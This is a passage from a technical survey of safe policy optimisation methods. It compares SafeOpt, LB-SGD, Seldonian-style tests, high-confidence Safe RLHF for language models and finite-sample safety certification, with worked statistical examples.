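Neither repair makes these methods suitable for large networks. SafeOpt and LoSBO search a grid, and a grid with 100 values for each of four parameters already has 100 million settings. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, describe a variant without a grid, but recommend it only for moderately many dimensions. Usmanova and colleagues compared LB-SGD with SafeOpt and with LineBO, which searches along one line at a time. The table gives computing times in seconds:

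| Problem | LB-SGD | LineBO | SafeOpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, 2 variables | 0.4 | 8.2 | 4.3 |
| Quadratic, 4 variables | 0.8 | 40.8 | 212.5 |
| Bell-shaped, 20 variables | 2.7 | 1,038.5 | Not run |

These times matter less if each evaluation takes a minute in a crash simulator, since LineBO's 1,038 seconds were spread over about 1,500 evaluations. The number of evaluations matters more, and LB-SGD already needed fewer on the quadratic problem with four variables. For a controller with two or three adjustable settings, safe Bayesian optimisation is still a sensible choice.

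### Testing before acceptance

The methods so far control every step. A team can instead train by any method it likes and accept the result only if it passes a statistical test on fresh data. Algorithms in the Seldonian framework, which Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019, work this way. They promise that

Pr(the returned policy has g(θ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

and return "No Solution Found" when the evidence is too weak. The framework counts this outcome as safe, which is reasonable if the team can keep using an existing safe policy.

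Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the framework to language models. Their method, high-confidence Safe RLHF, first sets aside part of the prompts. On the rest, it trains the model to be helpful with an adaptive multiplier, as in Safe RLHF, but adds a safety margin to the average cost so that the model is more likely to pass the test. It then generates answers to the reserved prompts, scores them with a cost model and calculates an upper bound on the average cost:

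average + t·(standard deviation)/√m,

where m is the number of answers and t comes from Student's t-distribution.

Suppose the average cost must be at most 0, δ is 0.1, and the reserved answers have an average cost of −0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 400 answers, the upper bound is about −0.02, so the model passes. With 100 answers, the bound is about 0.01, so the method returns no solution, although the model may well be safe. The number of answers needed depends on the margin and the noise, not on the number of weights, so the test is practical for very large models.

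The t-test assumes that the average of the sampled costs is normally distributed, which is approximately true for large samples. Chittepu and colleagues also offer a more conservative version that requires only bounded costs. If costs lie between −1 and 1, this version adds 0.107 to the average cost of 400 answers, and the model in the example fails the test.

With δ = 0.1, the whole procedure never returned an unsafe model in 30 runs on a model with 1.5 billion weights. This is consistent with the guarantee, since 30 runs without a failure rule out a failure rate above about 9.5% with 95% confidence. But every model passed the safety test, so the experiment didn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

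A second experiment tightened the limit on average cost from 0 to −12 in five steps and trained a model with three billion weights once at each level. Ordinary Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while the high-confidence version met all five. The margin added in training probably explains this better than the final test does, since the test can only accept or reject a model. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts. It rated the high-confidence version more helpful in 55 cases and Safe RLHF more helpful in 30. For harmlessness, the counts were 46 and 29.

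The guarantee covers the average score from the cost model, so errors in that model also affect the guarantee. Having people judge the reserved answers would be a more independent test.

The guarantee also applies to the procedure as a whole, not to each model it returns. If training always produces models slightly over the limit, a test with δ = 0.1 rejects about 90% of them, but every model that passes is unsafe. If a team retries after each rejection, the chance that at least one of 20 such models passes is about 88%, so a team that plans 20 attempts needs a much stricter test for each.

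*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) uses a test of this kind to select training data for policies that learn from recorded behaviour. With 200 calibration examples, some tasks never passed, which creates pressure to relax the standard. A variant that accepted even odds (δ = 0.5) reduced the cost on one task from 58.9 to 18.0 but raised it on another from 3.4 to 43.8. The average cost rose on five of the nine tasks.

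Another successor, *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026), blends a safe policy with an optimised one, using only data from the safe policy to set the proportions, so the optimised policy doesn't have to be run first. Suppose the safe policy takes a risky action 10% of the time, the optimised policy would take it 30% of the time, and the action fails in one case out of five. Reweighting the safe policy's failures by 30/10 gives a predicted failure rate of 6%, up from 2%. If the operator allows 4%, the blend can take the risky action about 20% of the time, or slightly less to allow for limited data.

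The method starts from the safe policy and moves toward the optimised one only while the estimated risk stays within the limit. Prinster and colleagues guarantee a limit on the expected loss, which is weaker than high confidence that each deployed policy stays within the limit. The blended policy can't use an action that the safe policy never takes, because there are no data about it. In experiments on designing biological molecules, moderate risk control also improved the results, since the system wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible designs.

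In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) leave the language model unchanged and choose among its answers by reward minus a multiplier times cost. They set the multiplier using a small number of prompts. This avoids retraining, but it limits only the expected cost and does not keep the high-confidence guarantee of earlier methods.

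The main designs compare as follows:

| Method | What the engineer needs | What it guarantees | Are trial policies safe? | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-space projection | A safe starting policy and a simulator | Every accepted policy passes the chosen scenarios | No | A system with two state variables |
| LB-SGD | A safe start and bounds on slope, curvature and noise | Every policy it runs is safe, with high probability | Yes | 20 variables without gradients |
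| SafeOpt | A safe start and bounds on slope, noise and norm | Every setting it tries is safe, with high probability | Yes | 4 variables in the comparison above |
| High-confidence Safe RLHF | Enough fresh test data and a reliable cost model | A chance of at most δ of returning an unsafe policy | No | Three billion weights |

LB-SGD and SafeOpt cannot be used when the constraint is a pass/fail check on a deterministic controller, because they need a bound on the constraint's slope and no such bound holds where the result jumps from pass to fail. The projection method can still reject bad candidates, but the safe step length it calculates becomes meaningless. A final test works as well with pass/fail results as with any others.

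### What finite tests can establish

Testing a policy on randomly drawn scenarios can bound its probability of failure. *SMC-ES* (2026), a method for designing control policies, uses a typical bound: with confidence at least 1 − δ, the probability that the policy fails in a random scenario, by breaking a limit or earning less than a stated reward, is at most ε. For a fixed policy, about ln(1/δ)/ε scenarios are enough if the policy fails in none of them, which is about 4,600 scenarios for ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01.

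Testing every update takes many more scenarios. If training involves 1,000 policies and the team wants 99% confidence in all of them together, each test needs δ = 0.00001 and about 11,500 scenarios, or 11.5 million in total. The team also has to draw new scenarios for each test, because reusing the same ones would gradually select policies that pass those scenarios, whether or not they are safe elsewhere.

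*PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) calculates how many samples are enough to find a safety certificate and justify it with the same data. Suppose we want 95% confidence that, from at least 90% of states, the next state is safe with probability at least 90%. If the set of possible certificates has a VC dimension (a measure of its flexibility) of 10, the formula calls for about 43,700 samples. If the certificate is fixed in advance, about 300 samples without a failure are enough. Both guarantees cover only one step into the future.

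Hand-picked scenarios, such as those that Cao and colleagues use, can expose a known hazard that random testing would rarely encounter. But passing them does not show how often the policy will fail in use, so a team that wants to state a failure rate also needs random scenarios.

Even a correct failure rate applies only to the conditions of the test. Chittepu and colleagues assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts after deployment as during training, but note that people may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection. If a model fails on one random prompt in 1,000, a user who tries 1,000 random prompts has about a 63% chance of finding a failure, and a user who learns from each attempt will probably find one sooner.
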